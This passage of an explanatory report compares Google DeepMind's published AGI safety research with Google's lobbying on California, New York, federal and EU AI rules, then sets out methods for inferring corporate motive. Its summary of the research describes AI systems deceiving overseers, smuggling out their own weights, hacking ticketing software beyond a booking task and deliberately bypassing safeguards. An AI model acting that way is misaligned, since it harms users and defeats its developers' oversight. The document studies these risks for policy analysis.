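# Explanations for the gap between Google DeepMind's risk research and Google's lobbying

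## What did DeepMind's researchers warn of, and what did Google ask lawmakers for?

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, builds the Gemini models and employs researchers who study how such models could do serious harm. It took its present form in April 2023, when Google merged its research group Google Brain with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, runs the laboratory. A separate division, global affairs, handles public policy and lobbying. Its president, Kent Walker, is Google's most senior public affairs official, according to Haeck (2025) in Politico.

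DeepMind's researchers have published detailed warnings that advanced AI could act against human intentions and cause severe harm. Google's policy staff have mostly asked lawmakers for light rules that apply uniformly across a country. The published statements show a gap between the two groups, but not that they contradict each other.

### The April 2025 paper

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) described how Google DeepMind means to avoid severe harm while it builds artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The paper's thirty authors include Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory and its chief AGI scientist. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which announced the paper on 2 April, defined AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The paper itself set a higher standard, requiring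 a system to match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

They group the dangers into four areas:

- Misuse: a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker might use one to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.
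- Structural risks: harm comes out of the interaction of many people, organizations and AI systems, so that no change to a single person or system would have prevented it.

The grouping depends on who, if anyone, intends harm, because that determines the remedy. A developer restricts a malicious user's access to dangerous capabilities, but with a misaligned system it has to treat its own product as the adversary. The areas overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

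The researchers concentrate on misuse and misalignment and set aside mistakes and structural risks. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well on mistakes by AI systems. Structural risks often require new norms or institutions, which a developer can hardly create alone.

Misalignment, the less familiar of the two chosen areas, generally means that an AI system acts in ways its developers know, or would recognize, to be against their intent. Shah and colleagues add that the system must cause the harm knowingly, but they use the word broadly. It covers a bias that a model has absorbed in training and a model that has come to hold that some harmful action is good, so deception is only one kind of misalignment. Their example is a system that gives confident answers it knows to be wrong,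 but which survive a human overseer's scrutiny.

Dragan and colleagues give a more everyday example. A user asks an AI system to book movie tickets, and the system hacks into the ticketing software to get seats that other people already occupy. Neither the user nor the developer intended a break-in, so a policy that deals only with malicious users would not cover this case. The same post describes a worse possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a system becomes aware that its goals differ from its instructions and deliberately tries to bypass the safeguards.

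Shah and colleagues define severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A fatal self-driving car crash falls below this threshold, since human drivers regularly cause such crashes, and the permanent destruction of humanity lies well above it. The researchers leave the exact threshold open and think society, rather than Google DeepMind, should decide it.

Shah and colleagues say they are highly uncertain about when powerful AI systems will arrive, but they find it plausible that developers will build them by 2030. They see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at the human level. They also find it plausible that AI systems will start to automate AI research, with each generation speeding up work on the next, which would leave people very little time to notice problems and react. For this reason they prefer safeguards that developers could quickly add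 to current methods. In 2025, the argument for the safety of existing models was that they could not cause severe harm even if they tried, but Shah and colleagues warned that this argument "may stop applying soon".

The researchers' plan against misalignment has two lines of defense. The developer first tries to train a system that pursues the intended goals, using AI systems to help humans judge answers that are too hard for them to judge unaided. In one version, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers before a human judge. Because some failures will get through, the developer then treats the finished system like an employee who might be a spy, limiting its access, logging its activity and monitoring it constantly. The researchers call the plan a roadmap and a research agenda with many open problems, and they do not claim to have a solution.

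The researchers take two positions on when to act, and lobbyists on opposite sides could each quote one. For most risks they favor "observe and mitigate", which means releasing a technology in stages, watching for harm, and tightening the safeguards where harm appears. They write that premature regulation can often backfire, and they cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without adverse effects on safety. For severe harm they reject this approach because waiting for the first case is too dangerous. As a precedent they cite the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by theoretical analysis. They call the drawback of precaution the evidence dilemma. Safeguards have to come before there is clear evidence of the danger, so they are more likely to be useless or counterproductive.

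The paper also says that technical work is not enough and that governance is "equally if not more important". If one developer guards against misuse and another does not, an attacker can switch to the less secure system, and competition can lower everyone's standards. The paper calls for a broad consensus on standards and best practices but leaves wider questions of governance outside its scope. Dragan and colleagues call for a coordinated international approach. Neither appeal is addressed to a legislature, and neither requests a binding rule, meaning a legal duty with a penalty for breach. Google's lobbyists were therefore not fighting a statute that the researchers had demanded in these appeals.

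### The submission to the White House

Twenty days before the paper came out, Google told the US government what it wanted from AI policy, in response to the Trump administration's request for comments on a planned AI Action Plan. Most of Google's twelve-page *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) concerns growth: electricity for data centers, export controls, access to copyrighted material for training, visas for engineers, and government purchasing. Google complained that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and ignored the costs of misguided regulation.

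Google's main request on frontier models (general AI models at or near the most capable of their time) was preemption, meaning a federal law would displace state laws on the same matter. In a summary on its blog, Google called the state rules a "chaotic patchwork". It wanted to replace them with a single national framework for frontier models, focused on national security. It wanted regulators of AI applications to build on each sector's existing rules and intervene directly only where that was demonstrably necessary.

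Google suggested that the Commerce Department and its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, create voluntary technical evaluations for major AI risks, write guidelines for responsible scaling and security, and research safety benchmarks. It also proposed an international norm of "home government" testing, in which a developer would cooperate with its own government on narrow assessments of capabilities that matter for national security, and other countries would accept the result instead of running their own. On pre-deployment testing, which examines a model for dangerous capabilities or behavior before its release, Google objected to duplicate tests that foreign governments might require for market access. In a passage on foreign trade barriers, it wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of underlying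 AI models.

Google acknowledged that bad actors can misuse AI, and it named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as cyberattacks. It also cited progress toward AGI as a reason for new federal efforts. DeepMind's researchers concentrate on two risks, misuse and misalignment, but Google's policy staff raised only misuse with the government in this document. Lack of space is unlikely to be the reason, since the document includes a long paragraph on patent review.

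The intended reader may explain some of this. The administration had announced that it wanted to enhance American dominance in AI, and weapons and cyberattacks are easier to present as national security concerns than a system that hacks a ticket office without being asked. That would explain why Google gave the second kind of risk less emphasis, but not why Google left it out entirely.

The omission also leaves Google's argument about liability incomplete. The company asked that developers not be held responsible for misuse by customers, and proposed that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's lifecycle should be responsible for that step. Applied to misalignment, this principle would seem to make the developer responsible, because the developer controls the training. Google did not draw this conclusion, and it is unclear from the text whether its writers had considered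 it.

### The state bills

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, had already tested Google's position on a binding rule. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the bill as it stood that June covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times as many as the most advanced models of the day. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down fully. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm" and put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2028, an accredited auditor would have had to certify compliance. The state could have sought penalties of up to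 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

The bill covered misalignment. Its definition of critical harm included mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a model that autonomously did what would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, which included autonomous behavior that no user had requested and that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The committee's staff presented the whole scheme as oversight to prevent the loss of control of autonomous systems.

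Google opposed the bill. According to Politico's *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), Alice Friend, the company's head of AI and emerging tech policy, wrote that June to assembly members and to the administration of Governor Gavin Newsom. In the newsletter's paraphrase, she argued that the bill would inadvertently undercut innovation without substantially addressing known risks and harms. If the word "known" was Friend's own, she was asking for legislation that follows observed harm, the approach that Shah and colleagues ruled out for severe harm ten months later. The evidence for this reading is thin, because it depends on one word in a newsletter's paraphrase. The paraphrase doesn't mention misalignment.

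Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, but some people in the industry supported it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported a statement of support from employees of leading AI companies, who said it was feasible and appropriate for developers to test whether their most powerful models can cause severe harm. Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google Brain, signed the statement. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

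He then convened a working group on frontier models, and in 2025 Wiener returned with SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) treated as the successor to the vetoed bill. It replaced liability with disclosure requirements. Large developers would have to publish their safety policies and follow them, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The bill also protected whistleblowers and set up a channel for reporting safety breaches. A requirement for independent audits from 2030 was dropped shortly before the final votes. Most of the duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including Google, and Transformer noted that most of these companies already published such material, though inconsistently. The bill became law in September 2025. It still covers misalignment,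 since it counts a model evading its developer's control as a source of catastrophic risk.

Google took no public position on SB 53. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025), an investigation of the company's lobbying in Sacramento, reported that Google had registered to lobby on 17 California bills that year and had stated a position on only one, on online age verification. Transformer reported that the industry raised its objections to SB 53 with Wiener's office mostly in private, but it attributed none of them to Google.

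A company with no public position on a bill may still be working against it. The Markup reported mainly on AB 566, a California bill that would make web browsers offer users an automatic way to refuse the sharing of their data. Google had no public position on that bill either, but it emailed small business owners under the name of the Connected Commerce Council, a group it helps fund, and asked them to sign a petition against the bill. The bill's author did not know of the emails until reporters asked him. This does not prove that Google did anything similar over SB 53, which has different stakes for its advertising business.

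Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, told Transformer for its article *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that he wrote the bill because AI companies had failed to live up to the spirit of voluntary safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Google was one of the companies that made them. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. It would have required them to test for safety, publish detailed safety policies and report incidents, and it would have barred them from releasing a model if their own tests found an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

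Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with language nearly identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the bill as passed in December 2025, on the agreement that lawmakers would enact her changes through an amendment in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the resulting law as requiring developers to publish risk frameworks and report safety incidents to state officials, in line with the California statute.

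Google has no public statement on record for or against RAISE. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York lobbying money on bills like this one. Lobbying spending shows that a company cares how a bill turns out, but not which clauses it wanted to change. With RAISE, those could have been anything from the ban on release to the wording of the incident reports.

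### What the trade associations said

Much of the rhetoric people remember from these fights came from trade associations. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led a coalition against SB 1047. CalChamber (2024) told senators in March that AI safety should be handled at the federal level and that the bill would add confusion. The tone was sharper in September. In CalChamber's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), the signatories agreed that regulatory efforts to promote AI safety were critical, but objected to the bill's "kill switches" and to guarantees they considered unrealistic.

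NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) says the bill's fundamental problem is that "it regulates model development instead of misuse". On that principle, the law would not cover a harm that begins in training and involves no malicious user. Nobody else in these debates came so close to rejecting misalignment as a ground for rules.

In New York, Tech:NYC, which the National Law Review identified as a trade group representing Google and Meta, urged Hochul to veto RAISE. The Computer & Communications Industry Association also wanted a veto. In another argument about misuse, it complained that the bill would hold developers responsible for what third parties do with their tools (CCIA, 2025).

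The trade associations' letters may not reflect Google's own views. The Markup found that Google reported paying CalChamber almost $100,000 for lobbying in 2025, and TechNet, another opponent of SB 1047, $2,500. Those payments came the year after the SB 1047 letters, however, and the chamber declined to answer a question about them. An association also speaks for many members, so its letter may be harsher or milder than any one of them would write. Google may well have been content to let others make the argument, but a NetChoice letter can't be treated as Google's own statement, because the company has left open whether it agrees.

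### The European code

In Europe, by contrast, the binding rule came first. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, after lobbying by Google that began before ChatGPT existed. The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, explain that the code details how companies should carry out those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties bind providers either way.

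In February 2025 Walker told Haeck that the draft was a "step in the wrong direction" at a time when Europe wanted to restore its competitiveness. On 30 July, three days before the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect, he announced that Google would sign the code. In his blog post, quoted by Kroet (2025), he warned that the Act and the code risked slowing AI development and deployment in Europe, and he singled out departures from EU copyright law and steps that slow approvals. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reports that Google signed the code in full despite these reservations.

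The code's safety and security chapter lists loss of control among the systemic risks that signatories must assess and mitigate, along with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. By signing, Google accepted, in one jurisdiction, commitments that treat misalignment as a proper concern of regulation. Its quoted reservations about copyright and approvals do not concern those commitments. However, Google faced the Act's duties anyway, and a company can sign the code because it is the most convenient way to comply, without endorsing every reason behind it.

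### The record and the gap

The following is Google's record on the five proposals up to June 2026, the month before Hassabis proposed a US testing body whose rules could become mandatory.

| Proposal | What it required or would have required | What Google said | Where the statement can be read | Misalignment as a ground for rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Safety protocol and shutdown capability before training; risk assessment before release; audits from 2028 | Opposed: would undercut innovation without substantially addressing known risks | Alice Friend's letter of June 2024, as paraphrased by Politico | Unmentioned in the paraphrase, though the bill covered it |
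| US AI Action Plan (consultation, 2025) | Nothing; the government was seeking proposals | Preempt state laws on frontier models; voluntary evaluations; "home government" testing | Google's response of 13 March 2025 | Unmentioned; misuse named |
| California SB 53 (2025, law) | Published safety policies, incident reports, whistleblower protection | No public position on record | None | No statement |
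| New York RAISE Act (passed 2025, then rewritten; law) | As passed: testing, safety policies, incident reports, no release at unreasonable risk. As amended: close to SB 53 | No public position on record | None | No statement |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Ways to meet the AI Act's duties, including assessment of systemic risks | Criticized the draft, then signed in full with reservations | Kent Walker's remarks to Haeck; his post of 30 July 2025, quoted by Kroet | Unmentioned in the quoted remarks; supported, in effect, by the signature |

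In this record, Google never argued in its own name that misalignment isn't real or that legislators should leave it alone. It has mostly been silent about misalignment, which is different from opposing rules on it, and its one act of support was a signature in Brussels.

Google's requests could still weaken rules on misalignment without mentioning the problem. A developer creates or prevents misalignment largely while it builds and trains a model, so a federal law that replaced state rules on frontier models with only voluntary evaluations would remove most of the legal means of dealing with it. Google opposed SB 1047, for example, which would have made developers answerable for what their models do unasked, and it could do so without mentioning that provision.

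Google DeepMind's researchers say that misalignment is one of two main sources of severe harm, that systems capable of it may plausibly exist by 2030, and that safeguards cannot wait for conclusive evidence. Google's policy staff have not mentioned misalignment to American lawmakers when discussing the same systems, and have asked for arrangements under which no binding rule would address it. These positions do not contradict each other, because the researchers never asked for such a rule and the lobbyists never denied the risk. The question is why Google does not raise with lawmakers a danger that its own researchers rank so high.

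There are three proposed explanations. The commercial explanation is that Google lobbies to protect its profit and its position against rivals, whatever its researchers find. The research explanation is that Google sincerely believes misalignment is an unsolved technical problem that law cannot yet usefully address. The international explanation is that Google deliberately leaves binding rules to international bodies and resists national ones in the meantime.

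## What behavior would tell one motive from another?

Google's stated reasons for its lobbying can't show which of the three explanations is right, because a company with any of these motives could give the same reasons. For example, a company might tell a legislature that a law on misalignment would be premature because nobody can yet measure the problem. It might say this because it believes it, because it mainly wants to avoid the cost of compliance and the argument is respectable and hard to refute, or because it is waiting for a treaty and doesn't want a national legislature to move first.

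### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver. The receiver hears the message and then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

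A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the danger of an AI model lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The company knows the figure, and the legislator considers every value equally likely. The legislator wants a rule as strict as the danger warrants, and the company wants one that is 0.1 less strict. If the legislator believed exact figures, the company would gain by understating the danger, so the legislator can't believe them. But the company can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The legislator then sets the strictness at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". If the danger is exactly 0.7, the company wants a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from the two rules. At any lower danger it prefers the laxer rule, and at any higher danger the stricter one, so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted rules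 that were laxer by 0.25 or more, no message about the danger would be credible.

How much a listener can learn from talk depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, full disclosure is possible when sender and receiver want the same thing, and the receiver learns nothing useful when their interests are directly opposed. Google and a legislature fall somewhere in between, since neither wants a catastrophe but only Google pays for compliance. Google's statements about danger should therefore be informative but imprecise. Its statements about its own motives deserve less trust, because almost any company would like lawmakers to think it sincere.

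Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, suggest treating the evidence from such statements as "this source said X" and not as X itself. In their example, a president's close adviser says that Congress agreed to negotiate over a pension reform after the president appealed to the public. The rival explanation is that the president's chief of staff bribed members of Congress. The adviser would probably say this if the appeal had worked, but might well tell the same story to hide bribes. The statement favors the public appeal only to the extent that the adviser would have been less likely to make it if there had been bribes.

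### Costly signals

Actions can reveal more than words if they are harder for people who lack the trait in question. In the standard model, from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), employers can't see how able an applicant is. Suppose they pay 2 to people they believe to be able and 1 to everyone else, and that the effort of a difficult course is as bad as losing 0.75 in pay for an able person and 1.5 for a less able one. Taking the course raises pay by 1, so only the able person benefits from it. Employers can then infer ability from the certificate, even if the course taught nothing useful.

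The inference depends on the two costs being different. If the course cost everyone 0.75, everyone would take it and no one could infer anything from the certificate. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems* gives the general condition that the net benefit of sending the signal must vary across types of sender.

People often overlook this condition when they judge companies. A large AI developer that endorses a law requiring expensive tests accepts a cost, but the same law may ruin its smaller competitors, in which case a company interested only in profit could endorse it too. Endorsing a bill that has no chance of passing exposes the company to no expense, so it should count as a statement rather than an action.

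A better signal would be a company that postpones the release of a profitable model for three months to run a safety test that no law requires. Giving up three months of sales makes more sense for a company that believes the test might find a dangerous fault than for one that cares only about profit. But a purely commercial company might also delay because it fears the lawsuits and lost customers that would follow an accident. The delay is therefore more informative when the feared harm would do less damage to the company's own finances.

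### Tests from case-study research

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to explain single events. They check rival explanations against detailed evidence of how the event came about. Van Evera, in *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, rates each prediction by its certainty and uniqueness. A prediction is certain if the explanation can't be true without it, and unique if no other known explanation makes it.

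An explanation has to pass a hoop test to survive. In Van Evera's example, a murder suspect who was out of town that day is innocent, but one who was in town is not necessarily guilty. In a smoking-gun test, a suspect seen holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is almost certainly guilty, but one whom nobody saw with a gun could still be guilty. Evidence that can settle both guilt and innocence, such as a security camera's film of a bank robbery, is rare. Most predictions are neither certain nor unique, and Van Evera calls tests of them straws in the wind.

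The same evidence can be strong or weak, depending on what the investigator assumes. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a horse trainer is found dead with a surgical knife. If the knife is so odd that he can only have meant to injure a horse with it, it is a smoking gun. If it is merely unusual, it is a straw in the wind. A leaked memo that told lobbyists to cite scientific uncertainty against a bill would raise the same difficulty. If the memo added that the real objection was cost, it would come close to proving the commercial explanation. If it only said that uncertainty was the most persuasive argument, a sincere company could have written it.

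Each of the three explanations has to pass a hoop test of its own:

- Under the international explanation, the company has to support a binding international rule once one is within reach.
- Under the research explanation, it has to be willing to change its position once researchers can measure misalignment reliably.
- Under the commercial explanation, it can't keep campaigning for rules that reduce its profits and help its rivals.

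The commercial explanation is the hardest to refute, because almost any act can be called profitable in the long run. Safety spending protects a company's reputation, and support for regulation earns goodwill. Van Evera warns that a theory can't be tested if every possible event would confirm it. The commercial explanation therefore needs to be limited, for example to gains that the company's managers could reasonably expect within a few years. That limit is somewhat arbitrary, but without one almost no behavior could count against the explanation.

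Failed hoop tests can make up for a lack of smoking guns by ruling out rival explanations, provided the true explanation is among those considered. In Collier's account of the story, Holmes rules out two human suspects, after which a few modest clues are enough to conclude that the horse was responsible.

### Six points of comparison

The table below lists what each of the three explanations predicts. The last column marks where two of them make the same prediction, so an observation there can't tell those two apart.

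| Point | Commercial explanation | Research explanation | International explanation | Where two predict the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the lobbying position changed | After a rival gains ground or a bill threatens a product | After a technical finding about risks or tests | When international talks open, advance or collapse | **Commercial and research**, if the event is a rival's surprisingly capable model |
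| Which clauses of a bill the company fights | The ones that cost it most in money, delay or liability | The ones that require something nobody knows how to measure or guarantee | The ones that commit a country before an international standard exists | **Commercial and research**, on a duty to guarantee that a model is safe |
| Response when testing methods improve | No change, or new objections | Opposition softens, and the company begins to propose rules based on the tests | No change on national law; the company promotes the tests for an international standard | **Commercial and international**, on national law |
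| Conduct when an international binding rule is on offer | Friendly while the rule is distant, resistant when it becomes costly and near | Judges it by the same technical standard as a national rule | Supports it, penalties included | **Commercial and research**, if the rule relies on immature tests; **commercial and international**, while it is distant |
| Private and public statements | Private requests concern cost and rivals more than public ones do | The same | The same | **Research and international** |
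| What the company gives up | Little, or things that cost its rivals more | Revenue or time, for safety work that no law requires | Some freedom of action, for a regime it does not control | **Research and international**, in that both predict a real sacrifice |

The clauses that would give the best evidence are those open to objection on cost or on technical grounds, but not both. A duty to keep full records of training and pay an outside auditor to read them would be expensive but technically simple. A company that accepts national rules in principle would have little reason to fight it unless it was worried about cost. A duty to sign a statement that a model is aligned, with no penalty if the statement is false, would cost almost nothing but have no scientific value. A company worried about the science should object more to this duty than to the first. A company waiting for international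 rules might object to both, but should relent if the law expired when a treaty took effect.

Improvements in testing should distinguish the research explanation from the other two, but a company can always ask for better tests, so someone has to decide when they are good enough. It would help to know beforehand what result the company would accept. A company that sincerely sees measurement as the obstacle should be able to say, at least roughly, which measurement is missing. If it raises the standard each time researchers meet it, a commercial motive looks more likely.

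Offering an international rule is a good test of motive only when there is a draft with duties, penalties and a date. A company that expects never to be bound by a treaty risks little by supporting one in principle. A vote or a public position on an actual text is stronger evidence, but the company might still prefer a mild treaty because it would replace stricter national laws, so the test has to compare how strict the treaty and those laws are.

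A difference in emphasis between a company's private and public statements is weak evidence of its motive. The company may keep a meeting private to protect trade secrets, and a lobbyist who speaks to a finance committee will naturally talk more about jobs than about misalignment. It would be stronger evidence if the company publicly praised a testing requirement but privately asked the bill's sponsor to delete it, because that would be hard to explain under either of the sincere explanations.

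### A worked calculation

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much a single observation should change an open-minded reader's view. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates of Google's motives.

As an illustrative example, each of the three explanations starts with a probability of one third, and the company then endorses a national law making model testing compulsory. A company with commercial motives would usually resist the law, but might endorse it to burden rivals or prevent something worse, so the probability of endorsement is perhaps 0.3. A company that considers misalignment a research problem might welcome testing as a way to learn more, so the probability is perhaps 0.6. A company that resists national rules until international ones arrive would rarely endorse such a law, so the probability is perhaps 0.1.

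The rule multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the probability of the observation under that explanation, then divides each product by the sum of all three. The products are 0.1 for the commercial explanation, 0.2 for the research explanation and about 0.033 for the international one. They sum to about 0.333, so the updated probabilities are 30, 60 and 10 percent. These match the three guesses only because the starting probabilities are equal and the guesses happen to add up to 1, which they don't have to do because each describes a different hypothetical company.

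Different guesses give different results, as the following table shows. Each set of figures lists the commercial, research and international explanations in that order.

| Assumption | Starting probabilities (%) | Probability of the endorsement | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guesses | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.1 | 30 / 60 / 10 |
| The law would hurt smaller rivals most | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.1 | 46 / 46 / 8 |
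| The required tests are unreliable | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.3 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 50 / 33 / 17 |
| The reader is suspicious from the start | 60 / 20 / 20 | 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.1 | 56 / 38 / 6 |

If the bill would handicap smaller rivals, the endorsement no longer helps distinguish the commercial explanation from the research one. If the tests are unreliable, the endorsement counts against the research explanation. Two people who disagree about whether the endorsement is proof of sincerity or a ploy may therefore agree about the company's character and disagree about the bill.

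The suspicious reader still considers the commercial explanation the most likely, but now gives the research explanation a probability of 38 percent, up from 20. Fairfield and Charman suggest that researchers can report the ratio between two likelihoods and let readers supply their own starting probabilities. Here that ratio is 2 to 1 in favor of the research explanation over the commercial one, for any reader who accepts the original guesses.

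A ratio of 2 to 1 is weak evidence. Fairfield and Charman convert such ratios to decibels by taking the base-10 logarithm and multiplying by ten. A ratio of 2 comes to 3 decibels, about the smallest change in loudness that a listener notices. They suggest treating evidence as decisive at around 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. An endorsement of a bill is unlikely to come close to that. Several weak observations can add up to a strong case, but only if each provides new information.

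Counting one decision several times makes an analyst too confident in the answer. Suppose the company announces its endorsement in a letter, then repeats it in a blog post and an interview with its chief executive. If an analyst applied the original guesses three times, the probability of the research explanation would rise to 89 percent. But once the letter is out, the blog post and the interview are likely under all three explanations, so they should hardly change the probabilities. The analyst has to estimate how probable each new item is given the explanation and everything already counted. A newspaper report and an interview can overlap in the same way, since the person interviewed may have learned the story from the newspaper.

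A later act can still be new evidence. For example, the bill's sponsor might offer to drop the testing clause, and the company might spend money to keep it in. Given the earlier endorsement, one might put the probability of this at 0.2 for a commercial company, 0.5 for a research-minded one and 0.2 for one waiting for international rules. If the three explanations started at 30, 60 and 10 percent, they would move to 16, 79 and 5 percent. This act changes the result, unlike a blog post, because the company spent money to keep a clause it could easily have let the sponsor drop.

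The calculation also assumes that exactly one explanation is true. *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* (Zaks, 2017) points out that mutually exclusive explanations are very rare. A company may worry about profit and also believe that the science isn't ready. A result of 60 percent for the research explanation means the analyst sees a 60 percent chance that this explanation is the right one, not that 60 percent of the company's motive is scientific.

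Fairfield and Charman treat mixtures of motives as separate hypotheses. For two motives they list five possibilities: predominantly one, both but mostly one, both about equally, both but mostly the other, and predominantly the other. "Mostly" is hard to define. One practical definition is that the main motive is the one an organization acts on when the two conflict, which can be observed, at least in principle.

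Adding a fourth hypothesis, that commercial and research motives matter about equally, means redoing the calculation with each hypothesis starting at 25 percent. If a company with mixed motives would endorse the testing law with probability 0.45, the probabilities after an endorsement are 21 percent for the commercial explanation, 41 for research, 7 for international and 31 for the mixture. Adding the hypothesis lowers the research explanation from 60 to 41 percent without any new fact about the company.

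Fairfield and Charman concede that assigning such numbers to qualitative evidence is substantially arbitrary. The numbers still help two people who disagree about a company's motives, because they can compare their guesses line by line and find which one they dispute.

### What lobbying records contain

Public records would be the natural place to check these predictions, but they cover some of the six points much better than others.

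Companies that lobby the US federal government file reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. According to PolicyRisk, the reports are quarterly, including for organizations that lobby on their own behalf. Under the text of the law on FindLaw, they list the specific issues, the bill numbers where practicable, the lobbyists' names, and the houses of Congress and agencies the lobbyists contacted. They also estimate the total money involved, but they don't have to give the side taken. In an essay on industry lobbying over climate change, Ackerman found that the reports could not show what lobbyists were telling Congress, and had to piece together companies' positions from many other sources.

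A federal lobbying report can show that a company began lobbying on a testing bill in a certain quarter, but not what it wanted from the bill. A jump in total spending doesn't show which bill the money went to. The reports therefore help narrow down when a company became interested in a bill, but they don't show whether its position changed.

The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (2018) also excludes from its definition of a lobbyist any employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying over three months, so a laboratory's chief executive could occasionally meet senators without being listed. If a trade association hires lobbyists, the client is the association and not its members. Testimony to a congressional committee and written comments in a public proceeding don't count as lobbying contacts either, although anyone can usually read them.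 These are often more useful to an analyst than the lobbying reports because they contain arguments about specific clauses, but the company prepared them for the public.

The reports may also omit lobbying that they are supposed to cover. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reviews compliance with the act, but the law does not require it to determine whether the reports cover all the lobbying that took place. Slobozhan, Sharma and Ormosi trained a statistical model to predict which bills attract lobbying and inferred that companies and other groups had probably lobbied on a sizable number of bills without disclosing it. They based this inference on the characteristics of the bills, so it is not direct evidence that anyone broke the law.

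Some states require lobbyists to disclose more. *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026), by the advocacy group Reinvent Albany, describes reports from Montana, Colorado, Nebraska, Wisconsin and Idaho that show whether a lobbyist supported or opposed a measure. New York was considering a bill to require the same. Colorado's rules are especially useful for questions of timing because professional lobbyists must report every change in a client's position on a bill, with dates, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Legislative Positions*. An analyst could compare those dates with the dates of product launches, research papers and international meetings. The *CHORUS* dataset collects positions that organized groups took on individual bills in 17 states, drawn from disclosures of lobbying and testimony.

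In letters to state legislators, like those that trade associations sent about SB 1047, groups usually support or oppose a bill and sometimes object to particular clauses. The letters are good evidence of what a group asked for but weaker evidence of its motive.

Organizations in the European Union's transparency register are asked to estimate their annual lobbying costs and list the EU laws and policies they try to influence. The European Commission separately publishes records of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. These records can show that a company met an official about the AI Act in a given month, but the company doesn't have to disclose in them which wording it wanted.

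None of these records reliably shows what a company said or which amendment it offered in a private meeting. To compare private and public statements, analysts depend on leaked documents, court cases, freedom of information requests and legislators willing to talk. Such material tends to surface when someone has a grievance, so it probably overstates how often companies say one thing in public and another in private.

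## Do commercial interest and rivalry after ChatGPT explain the gap?

The commercial explanation contains two claims that people often treat as one. The profit claim is that Google lobbies to protect its earnings. The race claim is that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a race between AI companies, which opened the gap between DeepMind's warnings and Google's lobbying. The profit claim could be true even if the race claim is false, because a company can lobby for profit without being in a race.

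The claim that rivalry after ChatGPT explains the gap is easier to test because the rivalry has a start date. If the claim is right, Google should have asked lawmakers for something noticeably different before November 2022.

### What changed inside Google

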